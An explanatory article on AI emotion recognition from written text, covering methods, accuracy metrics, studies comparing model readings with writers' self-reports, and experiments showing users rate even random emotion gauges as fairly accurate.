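# Emotion recognition from written text: what users' accuracy ratings show about feeling understood

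## What does an AI system do when it reads emotion from text?

Text-based emotion recognition infers a person's emotion from their written words alone. A program takes something a person typed, such as a diary entry or a chat message, and produces a label ("sad"), a score on a scale, or a sentence in a reply ("that sounds frightening"). Social scientists run such programs on speeches and social media posts. Journaling, wellbeing and companionship apps can run them on a user's words while the user waits for an answer, then use the result to help choose the reply.

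Developers of emotion-reading apps often cite users' ratings of how accurate the reading seemed as evidence for their apps. The strength of that evidence depends on how the program produced the reading and on what else "accurate" could mean.

### Products and their users

Journaling apps such as Rosebud comment on a diary entry and ask follow-up questions. Wellbeing apps such as Wysa offer conversation and exercises for stress or low mood, and companion apps such as Replika give the user a lasting character to talk to. But most people who talk to AI about their feelings seem to use a general-purpose assistant. *From Chatbots to Confidants* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 4,641 people in seven countries and found that 79.7% of those who used AI for emotional support used ChatGPT. Nearly half (49.4%) wanted help with stress and anxiety, 41.3% wanted to process or reflect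 on their emotions, and 17.6% wanted company. GMX's *A third of Brits use AI for emotional support* reports a poll of 2,000 people by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which a third had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, but only 5% had used a bot designed as a friend or romantic partner.

Estimates of how many people use chatbots for emotional support vary a good deal with the question and the sample. In a February 2026 survey, 10% of US adults said they ever use chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). Among adults under 30, one in five use them for emotional support (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University counted a broader category of "social, emotional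 and personal" uses and found a rate of 27% among US adults who use the internet.

Amat-Lefort and colleagues found an average of 28.9%, ranging from about 20% in France, Germany and the Netherlands to 59% in the UK. The UK figure is probably too high for the country as a whole because the respondents came from an online panel, those in the UK were mostly younger, well educated and of higher social standing, and the survey counted personal reflection as emotional support. Enock and Margetts, in *Large Language Models in the UK*, found 31%, counting only regular users of these models.

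Emotional use of AI looks much less common when measured as a share of conversations than as a share of people. Anthropic, the company behind the assistant Claude, reported in 2025 that 2.9% of conversations on Claude.ai were affective, meaning that people came for things like counselling, coaching or companionship. A survey would count someone who talked about a divorce once as an emotional user, even if they asked for help with spreadsheets every day and that one conversation made up a tiny share of their total.

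*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey report by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, found that 39% of people who use AI for social and emotional purposes agreed that it "understands me better than most people". This measures whether users felt understood, so it doesn't show how often the AI identified their feelings correctly.

### From message to reply

Suppose someone types "I'm fine, just tired. Mum's scan is tomorrow" into a journaling app. The software infers an emotion from this message, sometimes using earlier entries as well. It then selects a reply, either by a rule (if sad, send a comforting template) or by giving the emotion label to a text generator with an instruction about tone. The reply it displays may or may not state the inferred emotion. Users can rate the accuracy of the inference only if they see it; otherwise, they can judge only the reply. Each step can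 go wrong separately, so a correct label can still trigger a bad template, and a warm template can hide a wrong label.

The simplest way to infer emotion from text is to look the words up in a list. For each new term in *NRC VAD Lexicon v2*, Mohammad (2025) sought nine native English speakers to rate the feelings people associate with it from −3 (very negative) to 3 (very positive), then averaged the ratings and rescaled them to run from −1 to 1. The list now covers about 55,000 words and phrases. *Sentiment And Emotion Lexicons* describes an older list, which tags some 14,000 words yes or no for eight emotions, such as fear and trust. The newer list's ratings are very stable, with positivity scores from two random halves of the raters correlating at 0.99. But they measure what a word suggests to people in general, which may not be what one person means by it on a given occasion.

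*Language-based Valence and Arousal Expressions between the United States and China* (2024) scores a whole post by multiplying each word's score by that word's share of the post and adding up the results. Suppose, using invented scores, that "fine" gets 0.6, "tired" gets −0.4, and the other six words of the message, including the sentence about the scan, get zero. Each word makes up an eighth of the text, so the total is (0.6 − 0.4) / 8 = 0.025, which is almost exactly neutral.

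Developers train a classifier on thousands of whole texts labeled with emotions, adjusting a neural network until its outputs match the labels as closely as they can manage. Most recent classifiers are transformers, which represent each word based on the words around it, so they can treat "fine" in "I'm fine, just tired" differently from "fine" in "a fine day". *Politics of Feelings* (2026), which applies such a classifier to speeches in the US Congress, cites this use of context as the classifier's advantage over word lists.

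A classifier can only learn the kind of label its developers supply, and the labels usually come from readers. Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues (2025), in *SemEval-2025 Task 11*, ran a public competition in more than 30 languages and defined the target as "the emotion most people believe the speaker might have felt". They counted an emotion as present if at least two annotators chose it and its average intensity, on a scale from 0 to 3, exceeded 0.5. A system trained on these labels predicts what readers will think the writer felt, and they may be wrong.

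A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can read emotion from text without special training. The developer writes an instruction, either alone (zero-shot prompting) or with a few labelled examples (few-shot prompting). *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) describes a method that also includes earlier dialogue in the prompt to help with ambiguous cases.

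In *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2*, Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 in this way and won a competition to predict how writers had rated their own feelings. Their prompts included examples either from the same writer, in date order, or from a random mix of writers. The model output an emotion word such as "active", which a fixed table converted into scores for pleasantness and activation. In trials, asking for the numbers directly worked no better. The scores also tended to be too strong, so the team instructed the model to pick the weakest value that the text would support.

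Which method performs best depends on when the comparison was made. *Politics of Feelings* notes, based on work from 2023, that classifiers built for the task can beat large language models. In the English part of the 2025 competition, one of the two top teams combined several large language models, some with extra training, and scored 0.823 on the F1 measure defined below. Muhammad and colleagues' baseline, an older type of transformer classifier, scored 0.708.

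A general assistant usually doesn't separate these steps. It writes its reply word by word, without having to label the emotion. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, so something like a reading of emotion may exist inside such a network, although the user sees only the reply.

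### Categories and scales

Some systems assign categories, usually from a short list such as anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. They may assign several at once or rate the intensity of each. Others place the emotion on continuous scales, such as valence (unpleasant to pleasant), arousal (calm to excited) and dominance (submissive to dominant), as *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) describes them. Mohammad illustrates these scales by noting that "banquet" has higher valence than "funeral", "nervous" higher arousal than "lazy", and "fight" higher dominance than "delicate".

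A category also has a position on the scales. *Personality-affected Emotion Generation in Dialog Systems* (2024) places fear at −0.62 for valence and sadness at −0.63, so the two are almost equally unpleasant. Their arousal values are 1.09 apart, with fear at 0.82 and sadness at −0.27. If the writer of the message about the scan feels fear and the app outputs sadness, the app scores almost perfectly on a test of valence alone, despite choosing the wrong category.

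Fear and anger are both unpleasant and activated, but they differ in dominance, which the same source scores at −0.43 for fear and 0.25 for anger. *Evaluating Human-LLM Representation Alignment* (2025) uses a quiz to teach its participants this distinction, in which the correct answer for an unpleasant, activated state with some sense of control is anger. But it defines dominance as control over what one feels, while Mohammad asked about control of the situation, so two dominance scores may not measure the same thing. Many studies omit dominance. In the competition that Hryhoryeva and colleagues entered, for example, the writers rated only their valence, from 0 to 4, and their arousal, from 0 to 2.

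### Four questions about one message

Say that outside readers call the message about the scan neutral or sad, and that the writer reports fear.

A researcher can check whether a reading matches the writer's self-report by collecting the self-report, preferably before the writer sees the reading, and comparing the two. "Sad" fails this test, though it would match some of the readers' labels. Messages like this one, which play down the feeling, are hard for current methods to read. In *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested nine models from 2025 on apparent and hidden emotions, and every model did worse on the hidden ones. GPT-5 fell from 60% to 32% in English, and none of the nine scored above 39% on hidden emotions.

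Finding out whether the writer considers the reading accurate requires asking them to rate it after they see it. They might well give "sad" four out of five, because the evening is also sad and the word is close enough.

Whether the writer feels understood depends on the whole reply, including its tone, its timing and which parts of the message it addresses. Judging whether the writer is better off requires looking at what happens afterwards, such as their mood an hour later, how they sleep and whether they ring a relative. It also requires a comparison with what would have happened without the reply, since moods often lift by themselves.

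Now take two replies. One goes: "It's sad, watching someone you love go through this. You don't have to be fine tonight. What's your mum like?" The other goes: "You are experiencing fear. Here are five techniques for managing fear before a medical appointment." The writer's reactions might be these:

| Question | Reply that names sadness | Reply that names fear |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reading match the self-report? | No | Yes |
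| Does the writer call it accurate? | Mostly | Yes |
| Does the writer feel understood? | Yes | No, it grates |
| Is the writer better off? | Calmer that evening | No change |

AI systems can give replies that grate. Lv and colleagues gave their models the case of a woman who had cooked an anniversary dinner and whose husband came home late without a gift. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings, then moved on to communication frameworks and "optional solution menus".

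Studies can ask users some of these questions separately. In *SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025), 109 employees of a technology company rated every AI reply in 695 conversations on seven qualities. The study also measured their mood before and after each conversation. Employees rated "affective understanding" separately from the appropriateness of the response. But they rated affective understanding by whether the AI showed that it could "recognize and understand my emotions/feelings", so a single score covers both accuracy and feeling understood.

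### Measures of agreement

Measuring accuracy means quantifying how well the system's readings agree with a reference, either the writers' self-reports or observers' labels. In a hypothetical set of 100 messages, the writers report fear in five and the system reads fear in five, with one message in both groups.

| | Writer reports fear | Writer reports no fear |
|---|---|---|
| System reads fear | 1 | 4 |
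| System reads no fear | 4 | 91 |

Raw agreement is 92%, which sounds excellent. F1 ignores the 91 easy cases. It combines precision, the share of the system's "fear" readings that are right (1 in 5), with recall, the share of fearful messages that the system finds (also 1 in 5):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.20

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all the emotions, so a rare emotion counts as much as a common one.

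Cohen's kappa corrects raw agreement for the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The system and the writers each label 5% of the messages "fear" and 95% "no fear". By chance, they would agree on 90.5% of the messages (0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905). Their observed agreement is 0.92, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A program that never outputs "fear" would reach 95% raw agreement on these messages but have a kappa of zero.

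Statisticians call high agreement with low kappa the kappa paradox (*Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects*). *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* includes a case where kappa drops below zero. Kappa also tends to be higher when all the categories are about equally common, so a kappa from messages where fear is rare is hard to compare with one from messages where it is frequent.

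Scores on scales need other measures. Mean absolute error is the average distance between the reading and the reference, regardless of direction. Pearson's correlation, r, is the covariance of the two sets of scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. It runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the scores rise and fall together. Correlation can be high even when the errors are large. If a writer rates three days at 0, 1 and 2 for valence and the system outputs 2, 3 and 4, the correlation is 1, but the mean absolute error is 2 because every reading is two points too high.

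The competition that Hryhoryeva and colleagues entered calculates the correlation both between users and within each user. A system can do well between users by distinguishing generally gloomy people from generally cheerful ones, yet fail to detect when a cheerful person is frightened one evening. For a journaling app that follows one person from day to day, the within-user correlation is the relevant one.

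## How closely do AI readings match what writers say they feel?

AI readings only loosely match what writers say they feel. Recent models do about as well as strangers who read the same text, and often better, but strangers don't do very well either. Most published accuracy scores compare AI readings with labels chosen by other readers, so they don't measure how well the AI matches the writer's own report.

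### Observer labels and GoEmotions

Researchers use observer labels mostly for convenience. They can download thousands of comments and pay people to read them, whereas collecting self-reports means finding the writers and asking them, ideally soon after they wrote. *Fluent but Unfeeling* (Shu, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) lists 14 earlier emotion datasets, 13 of which have labels from crowdworkers, experts or trained annotators. The exception is ISEAR, a 1994 collection in which people described times when they had felt each of seven set emotions.

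Fine-grained work usually starts with *GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020), for which people labeled 58,000 English Reddit comments with 27 emotions or "neutral". *Uncovering the Limits of Text-based Emotion Detection* (2021) reports that at least three raters read each comment, and that the team kept only comments on which two or more agreed on a label. "Neutral" can also mean that a rater couldn't clearly assign an emotion. According to the dataset's Hugging Face page, all the raters were native English speakers from India, so they may have read some comments differently from the people who wrote them.

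The *GoEmotions* team filtered its list of emotions in a similar way. It considered 56 categories and removed those that raters seldom chose, often disagreed about or found hard to detect from text, according to a Google Research blog post. This makes sense for a dataset that readers have to label, but it drops some of the emotions that writers feel and readers can't see. A test built from the remaining categories is probably easier than recognizing what writers feel.

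Demszky and colleagues' classifier reached an average F1 of 0.46 on their dataset, GoEmotions. Researchers still use it to test current models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026). A high score can partly reflect familiarity with the dataset's labeling conventions. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) reports that one system with no training on GoEmotions classified 306 of 2,034 "joy" comments as anger and another 169 as sadness. The suggested reason is that "joy" in that test merges many finer positive emotions, so the label may not match the everyday meaning of the word. A classifier trained on GoEmotions can learn this convention and score higher without getting any closer to the feelings of the Reddit users, who were never asked what they felt.

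### Authors compared with their readers

In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) recruited 123 social media users in the United States, who uploaded 729 of their own posts from the past year and ticked every emotion they believed each post expressed, using the 28 GoEmotions categories. Six other people then labelled each post from the same list. Three shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these. Five language models did the same task: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

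The team took a majority vote among the human annotators and another among the models, then calculated Cohen's kappa with the authors' labels for each emotion. The values ran from 0 (chance level) to 0.45. Anger, love and sadness did comparatively well, and realization, relief and approval did worst. The macro-averaged scores were these:

| Who read the posts | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 with seven broad groups |
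|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators who shared the author's demographics | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Annotators who did not | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.54 |

The models outperformed the first group only because they had higher recall. They selected more emotions, so they caught more of the author's, but each selection was no more likely to be right. Authors labeled 6.3% of their posts neutral, while the models' majority vote labeled 0.1% neutral. An app that shows the user a single emotion would benefit little from a model's ability to select many.

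The last column shows the results of merging the 28 categories into seven, which should remove most of the errors if the models mostly confuse near-synonyms such as joy and excitement. Merging helped, but the F1 was still only 0.54, and in many cases the models chose a substantially different emotion from the writer's. Telling the models the writer's age, gender and race made almost no practical difference, and the median F1 per post stayed at 0.4.

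Li and colleagues asked writers which emotions their posts *expressed*, and someone who posts cheerfully on a miserable day might tick "joy". Agreement with what writers felt could be even lower. Only 44% of the posts were pure text. The rest included images, which both the annotators and the models saw, so the study doesn't isolate how well they read emotions from words. Two of the researchers checked the writers' labels and flagged 9.2% as having no reasonable basis in the post, but kept them in the analysis. The models date from around 2024.

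A study of customer service chats found an even wider gap between writers and human readers. Labat, Demeester and Hoste (2025), in *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*, had 179 Dutch speakers play customers with problems such as a cancelled flight. They told the participants that they were chatting with software, though student workers wrote the replies. Each participant then labelled their own messages from their first conversation, and three outside annotators labelled the same messages. The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does, but can also handle several annotators and give partial credit when two sets of labels overlap. Alpha was 0.61 among the annotators, but only about 0.21 between the annotators and the participants.

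Observers can agree with one another about an emotion and still disagree with the writer, as happened with gratitude. The annotators agreed almost perfectly on which messages expressed it (Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several raters, was 0.96). But among the messages that either an annotator or the participant labelled as grateful, both did so only 28% of the time, and in 56% of cases only the annotator did. Labat and colleagues think the annotators relied on explicit cues such as "thank you", which people also type out of politeness. For fear, relief and admiration, by contrast, the participant alone reported the emotion in more than 70% of cases.

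The participants were mostly in their early twenties, were acting out a scenario and, unlike the main annotators, had no training in using the labels. This probably explains some of the gap.

### From observer labels to self-reports

In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) tested whether models trained on observers' emotion ratings can predict speakers' self-reports. They trained the models on podcast clips and tested them on two other collections of recordings. Some models used the audio and others used only transcripts, so the transcript results are the closest to text-based emotion recognition.

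Their measure, the concordance correlation coefficient, works like Pearson's correlation, with 1 as a perfect score, but also falls when the predictions are too high, too low or too bunched together. In one collection, MuSE, speakers rated their own valence and activation (also called arousal) right after each unscripted monologue. For valence, the two transcript models scored 0.62 and 0.64 against observers' ratings, but only 0.32 and 0.31 against the speakers' own. Part of the drop might be because observers rated short segments and speakers rated whole monologues, but averaging the models' predictions over each monologue didn't close the gap.

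The models could barely predict how activated speakers said they felt. The transcript models scored only 0.11 against observers' ratings and less than 0.1 against the speakers' own. An audio model scored 0.48 against observers but 0.03 against speakers, which suggests that the voice contains cues to how activated a person sounds but few to how activated they say they feel. gpt-oss-20B, a general language model with no special training, did about the same from transcripts, scoring 0.34 for valence and 0.04 for activation. AI also read valence better than arousal in the PAIR field study.

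In the other collection, IEMOCAP, the transcript models' valence scores barely dropped, from about 0.4 against observers' ratings to just under 0.4 against self-reports. But IEMOCAP consists of acted conversations, and the actors rated themselves after watching their own recordings, somewhat as observers would. El-Tawil and colleagues think the difference in timing probably explains why the two kinds of label agree better there.

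Readings also seemed more accurate when the subject mattered to the speaker. When the team sorted the MuSE monologues by personal significance, gpt-oss-20B's valence score was 0.8 at the highest of five levels, 0.49 at the next and near zero at the bottom two. I would be cautious about the 0.8, but if the pattern carries over to text, an app might read an entry about a divorce much better than one about the commute.

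 The same model assigned the significance levels, and 273 monologues spread over five levels leave small groups.

Typed text may also carry more of the emotion than a transcript of speech does, because a speaker can express some of it through tone of voice, while a writer has only words and punctuation.

### Tests of newer models

Two benchmarks from May 2026 compare models' readings with people's own emotion labels and include models that were current early that year. For one of them, *CAREBench*, Sun, Gross and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 short accounts of recent emotional events from people in the UK and US. A chatbot interviewed each person and assembled the answers into a story, mostly in the person's own words, and the person then corrected the story. The writers chose as many positive and negative emotion labels as they liked and rated the intensity of each side. For 500 of the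 stories, five strangers read the text and guessed the writer's answers. Six language models did the same.

| Agreement with the writer | Human observers | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative labels, F1 pooled over all labels | 0.543 | 0.621 | 0.614 |
| Positive labels, F1 pooled over all labels | 0.525 | 0.535 | 0.517 |
| Positive labels, F1 averaged over stories | 0.615 | 0.490 | 0.556 |
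| Negative intensity, error (lower is better) | 0.324 | 0.237 | 0.251 |
| Positive intensity, error (lower is better) | 0.259 | 0.213 | 0.210 |

Both models beat the strangers on negative emotions and on intensity. On positive emotions, the result depends on the method used to calculate F1, and all six models tended to miss hope, gratitude and inspiration. The human scores are averages over individual observers, so a pooled vote of five people might do better. Still, these results are good evidence that a current model can read a clear emotional story at least as well as one stranger can.

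*AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test and closer to how people use a chatbot. It uses 200 recorded conversations between 11 people and various AI models on assigned topics such as money, friends and hobbies. The participants tagged shifts in their own emotions turn by turn, choosing from 20 words such as "nervous" and "jittery". Eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, then tried to predict the tags. Their F1 scores ranged from 0.106 to 0.141, and the differences between models were not statistically significant. With partial credit for words of similar valence and arousal, they rose to between 0.227 and 0.278.

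The 0.14 result doesn't show that the models are nearly useless, because tagging was optional, so participants may have felt emotions they didn't tag, and exact matches among 20 overlapping words are hard to get. Lubrano and colleagues compared the models with three human annotators on seven conversations, but the results they highlight concern participants' preferences and yes-or-no judgments, which don't show how well a person would have predicted the emotion words. With only 11 participants, a few unusual people could also move the results a lot.

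Much of the difference between the two benchmarks probably comes from the kind of text they use. CAREBench's writers set out to explain an emotional event, while a message in a chat about hobbies may contain hardly any sign of what the person feels. Journal entries presumably fall in between.

### Why readings go wrong

Often the information simply isn't in the text. One author in Li and colleagues' study wrote "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove" and labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism, which a reader would have to guess from a smiley. Many of the other badly misread posts were replies on Reddit that had lost the conversation around them. Events can mislead as well. Shu and colleagues hid the emotion words in about 33,700 Reddit posts, in phrases such as "I feel afraid", and had 14 models, including GPT-4o, fill them in. One writer had just won a part in a film, which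 sounds like good news, but was afraid because the director didn't know that they couldn't act. The models seldom found the exact word, although some identified the basic emotions behind it. (Hiding the word makes the test harder than reading the original post.)

In such cases, readers don't know the writer's appraisal of the event, such as whether they can control it and who is to blame. When Sun and colleagues gave the models the writers' own appraisal ratings, almost every model predicted intensity better. When the models used appraisals they had generated themselves, most predictions got worse. GPT-5.2's F1 for negative labels, averaged over stories, fell by 0.10. The generated appraisals tended to use exaggerated emotional language, so asking a model to reason at length about a user's feelings may lead it to overstate them without adding information.

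Irony reverses the apparent meaning of the words. Li and colleagues give the example "I love morning classes", which could express joy or annoyance depending on who wrote it. A word list would count "love" as positive either way. Restraint causes a similar problem. In one of Lv and colleagues' test items, a senior employee dismisses a junior colleague's proposal as immature, and the colleague replies, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Most models labeled the reply as hurt, while the experts who wrote the item intended dissatisfaction. Because the colleague is fictional, the models' answers are compared with the experts' intention, not with a writer's own report.

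Writers often don't say how strongly they feel. "I'm annoyed about the train" could describe mild irritation or fury, and the observers in CAREBench rated negative emotions as slightly less intense than the writers did. Mixed feelings are also common, and a single label can't capture them. In Li and colleagues' study, writers gave two or more labels to 62% of their posts that expressed any emotion. In CAREBench, 456 of the 1,000 stories involved positive emotions and 771 involved negative ones, so at least 227 involved both.

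Models seem to separate positive from negative emotions better than they distinguish finer shades. In *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026) examined the internal representations of seven language models as they processed GoEmotions comments. When the team grouped these representations without using the labels, the clearest split was between positive and negative. A simple classifier could still recover many finer distinctions, but these had less influence on how the representations were organised.

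People differ in how they put feelings into words. In AttuneBench, the partial-credit score was 0.310 for participants without a mental health diagnosis and 0.202 for those with one, and all 11 models scored lower for the second group. Only five participants had a diagnosis, and the list of 20 words may suit them less well, but a wellbeing app could easily have many users like them. The F1 scores of 0.32 and 0.28 in Li and colleagues' study suggest that shared background helps human readers a little. Accuracy also varied by language in Lv and colleagues' test, where GPT-5 identified 58% of the hidden emotions in the Chinese version and 32% in the English version. A developer can't assume that a score from one population or language will hold in another.

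### Is self-report the right reference?

All of these comparisons treat the writer's answer as correct, so an error in that answer counts against the AI. The answer can be wrong because people forget how they felt, lack the right word or pick the answer that makes them look better. It may also depend on when someone asks, as the contrast between MuSE and IEMOCAP suggests.

Inconsistency in people's own ratings can limit how high a model scores. Suppose people rate the same feeling twice and their two ratings correlate at 0.64. Under the usual assumption that the errors are random, even a perfect reading of the underlying feeling would correlate with a single rating at only √0.64, or 0.8. A model that scored 0.5 would then be 0.3 below the achievable maximum, rather than 0.5 below. Li and colleagues had each writer label each post only once, so their data can't be used to estimate that maximum.

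A critic might go further and say that outsiders sometimes know what a writer feels better than the writer does. For example, it is hard to believe someone who types three paragraphs of insults and then reports feeling calm.

The right reference depends on the claim. If an app tells a user "you are feeling sad", it makes a claim about the user's experience, about which the user has evidence that no reader has. Shu and colleagues defend self-report on these grounds, noting that it remains a cornerstone of research on felt emotion. Observers' labels are a good reference for other claims, such as whether a comment is abusive or how an email will come across to its recipient. Readers can establish that the insulting message sounds angry, but whether its writer is angry is a separate question. If the writer's first answer to that question was wrong, the most natural correction is what the writer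 says an hour later.

Replacing self-reports with observer labels wouldn't remove the error either. Observers see only the text, and they can all make the same mistake, as the annotators probably did with "thank you". Li and colleagues kept the author labels that looked spurious to them because no outsider could verify what the author had felt.

So the objection is a reason to collect better self-reports. Researchers can ask writers what they feel at the time of writing, let them choose several emotions and rate the intensity of each, and include a "none of these" option. Asking some writers twice would also let researchers estimate how consistent the answers are, and therefore how high a score any reader, human or AI, could reach.

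## What does it show when users call a reading accurate?

When users call a reading accurate, their rating shows that it didn't clearly contradict how they saw themselves at the time. This is some evidence that the reading is right, because users do notice large mistakes. But people have also given fairly high ratings to readings that had no connection with what they wrote, and a reading can change what people later say they feel.

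Showing users a reading and asking "Was this right?" seems like a convenient substitute for collecting a self-report. Researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz, tried this with a device called the E-meter, first using a version with random output and then one that worked.

### A gauge with random output

The E-meter was a web page with a text box and a gauge that moved as the user typed. For the pilot, Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2017), in *Dice in the Black Box*, asked 12 people to write a paragraph about each of three events from the past three days that had affected them emotionally. They told the participants that an intelligent algorithm was interpreting their feelings. In fact, the program ignored what the words meant. For every word of more than four letters, it moved the gauge slightly up or down at random, with a bias that slowly carried it towards one end. Skipping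 the short words gave the impression that it was filtering out uninformative ones, such as "is" and "the".

The participants then rated the gauge's accuracy from 1 (very inaccurate) to 7 (very accurate). The median rating was 5, or "slightly accurate", and nearly twice as many people rated the gauge accurate as inaccurate.

Many of them had tested the gauge. One typed "father" and "trust", saw the gauge rise both times, and concluded that it was treating family and trust as good things. If a rise and a fall are equally likely, two happy words will both raise the gauge one time in four. Another participant added a couple of positive words to the end of a very negative piece. The gauge hardly reacted, and the participant found this "somewhat impressive", presumably because it looked like a judgement of the whole text. Between them, the two participants took both a reaction and the lack of one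 as evidence that the gauge worked.

Participants also made excuses for the gauge. "I did not give it enough to work with", one wrote. Another first called it somewhat inaccurate because one of the three events had been negative, then noted that the other two were very positive and settled on "rather accurate".

Three participants wrote as if the gauge could detect their real mood, not just the mood of the text. One of them rated the writing's mood at 3, while the gauge seemed to show 1. This participant thought the text alone deserved a milder reading, but added that the week had been emotionally challenging. People who think this way compare the reading with both what they wrote and what they felt, and it may match only one of them.

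The pilot is weak evidence about how often any of this happens. It had only twelve participants. Four were contacts of the researchers, who changed the system after each one to fix the problems that person had exposed, and the other eight were volunteers from a Reddit community for surveys. Random output is also sometimes right. If the gauge is equally likely to drift either way, it will end up on the correct side for about half of the people whose writing is clearly positive or clearly negative. No comparison group used a working gauge, so the pilot can't show how much higher a real reading would have scored. It does show that users can give a respectable rating to a system whose output is random.

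### A gauge that worked

In *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) replaced the previous version's random movements with a simple model. They trained a linear regression on 6,249 short entries by 164 users of EmotiCal, a mood-tracking app, who had rated their own mood with each entry. Unlike most emotion classifiers, this one learned from self-reports. It gave a weight to each of the 600 words that best predicted mood and updated the total as the user typed.

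On entries held back from training, the model's predictions accounted for a quarter of the variation in people's mood ratings (R² = 0.25), which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.5. The mean absolute error was 0.95 on a scale from −3 to 3, or about 16 points on the 0-to-100 gauge.

Springer and Whittaker recruited 41 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked each to write at least 100 words about an emotional experience from the past week. The median accuracy rating was "accurate", one step above the pilot study's "slightly accurate".

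Users rated the working model higher than the random gauge in the pilot, but the difference didn't last. For *Progressive Disclosure* (2018), Springer and Whittaker had another 74 people use the same model, and the median rating was "slightly accurate", the same as for the random gauge. The ratings clustered around two separate values, so the median hides a split between users who liked the readings and users who didn't. The pilot had different participants and a different writing task, so this doesn't prove that users found the working model no better than the random gauge. But a developer who knows only that the median rating is "slightly accurate" can't tell whether the system works.

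Accuracy ratings may partly reflect what users expected before they tried the system. Before typing anything, the 74 participants watched animations of the E-meter responding to Latin filler text and predicted how accurate it would be for them. Their predictions averaged 4.57 for a version that highlighted individual words and 4.24 for the gauge alone, both slightly above the midpoint if the scale had seven points, as in the other studies.

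### When ratings follow mistakes

The experiment with 41 people also tested whether users rate the E-meter as less accurate when its reading differs from their own. After writing, each person rated how positive or negative their writing was, and how positive or negative they thought the E-meter had rated it. *What Are You Hiding?* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018), a shorter account of the same experiment, gives the scale as 1 ("strongly negative") to 7 ("strongly positive"). The gap is the absolute difference between the two answers. For example, if someone felt that their writing was strongly negative (1) and thought the E-meter had rated it slightly negative (3), the gap is 2.

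Among the 23 people who saw only the overall gauge, perceived accuracy fell as the gap grew, with a strong correlation of −0.898. The other 18 also saw their words highlighted as they typed, in green for positive and orange or red for negative. In this group, the correlation was −0.175 and not statistically significant. Because the group was so small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.59 to 0.32, so a moderate link could still exist, but it would be clearly weaker than in the first group.

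Springer and Whittaker summarised both groups in one equation:

rating = 6.99 − 1.74 × gap − 1.41 × highlighting + 1.06 × gap × highlighting

Highlighting is 1 for people who saw it and 0 for the rest. The equation gives these ratings:

| Gap between the user's judgement and the gauge | Gauge only | Gauge with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
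| 3 | 1.8 | 3.5 |

People who agreed with the gauge thought less of it when they could see how it treated each word. One had written "I was not thrilled" and saw "thrilled" counted as very positive. Another complained, "Family is bad for me but it was marked in green." The total may have been about right, since errors on single words can cancel out. Users who saw only the gauge never learned of these errors.

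People who disagreed with the gauge, however, tended to judge it less harshly when they could see the highlighting. In earlier interviews with 12 students, one who had written about a best friend's arrest considered the gauge inaccurate and untrustworthy. After seeing the highlighted words, the student worked out that the program had counted "best friend" as positive, which explained the wrong reading but did not correct it.

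The gauge-only result is the best evidence for accuracy ratings. When the gauge contradicted users, they said so, and one called it "highly inaccurate" because the experience had clearly been a negative one. The student interviews showed a similar correlation (−0.748) between the gap and perceived accuracy. A developer whose app gets poor ratings therefore has good reason to think something is wrong with its readings, or at least with how it presents them.

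A high rating is harder to interpret, because the same person supplied both values used to calculate the gap, after watching the gauge. Users who had decided the gauge was accurate might well describe their writing as about as negative as the gauge had suggested, either to be consistent or because the gauge had persuaded them. The correlation of −0.898 would then partly measure how consistent users' own answers were. The study didn't record what users thought of their writing before the gauge moved, so it can't separate this effect from real agreement.

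The question was also easy. Users judged whether a single needle pointed to the correct side, and by about the right amount. A reading of "negative" is correct for fear, sadness and anger alike, so the E-meter's ratings are not evidence that users would catch the mistakes of an app that has to tell fear from sadness. Users also rated how positive their *writing* was, which can differ from how they felt.

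The highlighting makes it harder for developers to compare ratings across apps. Both groups used the same model, with the same errors on average, but the display changed both the level of the ratings and how they related to the gap. A company could raise its score without improving its readings, either by hiding the workings of a fairly good system or by revealing those of a poor one.

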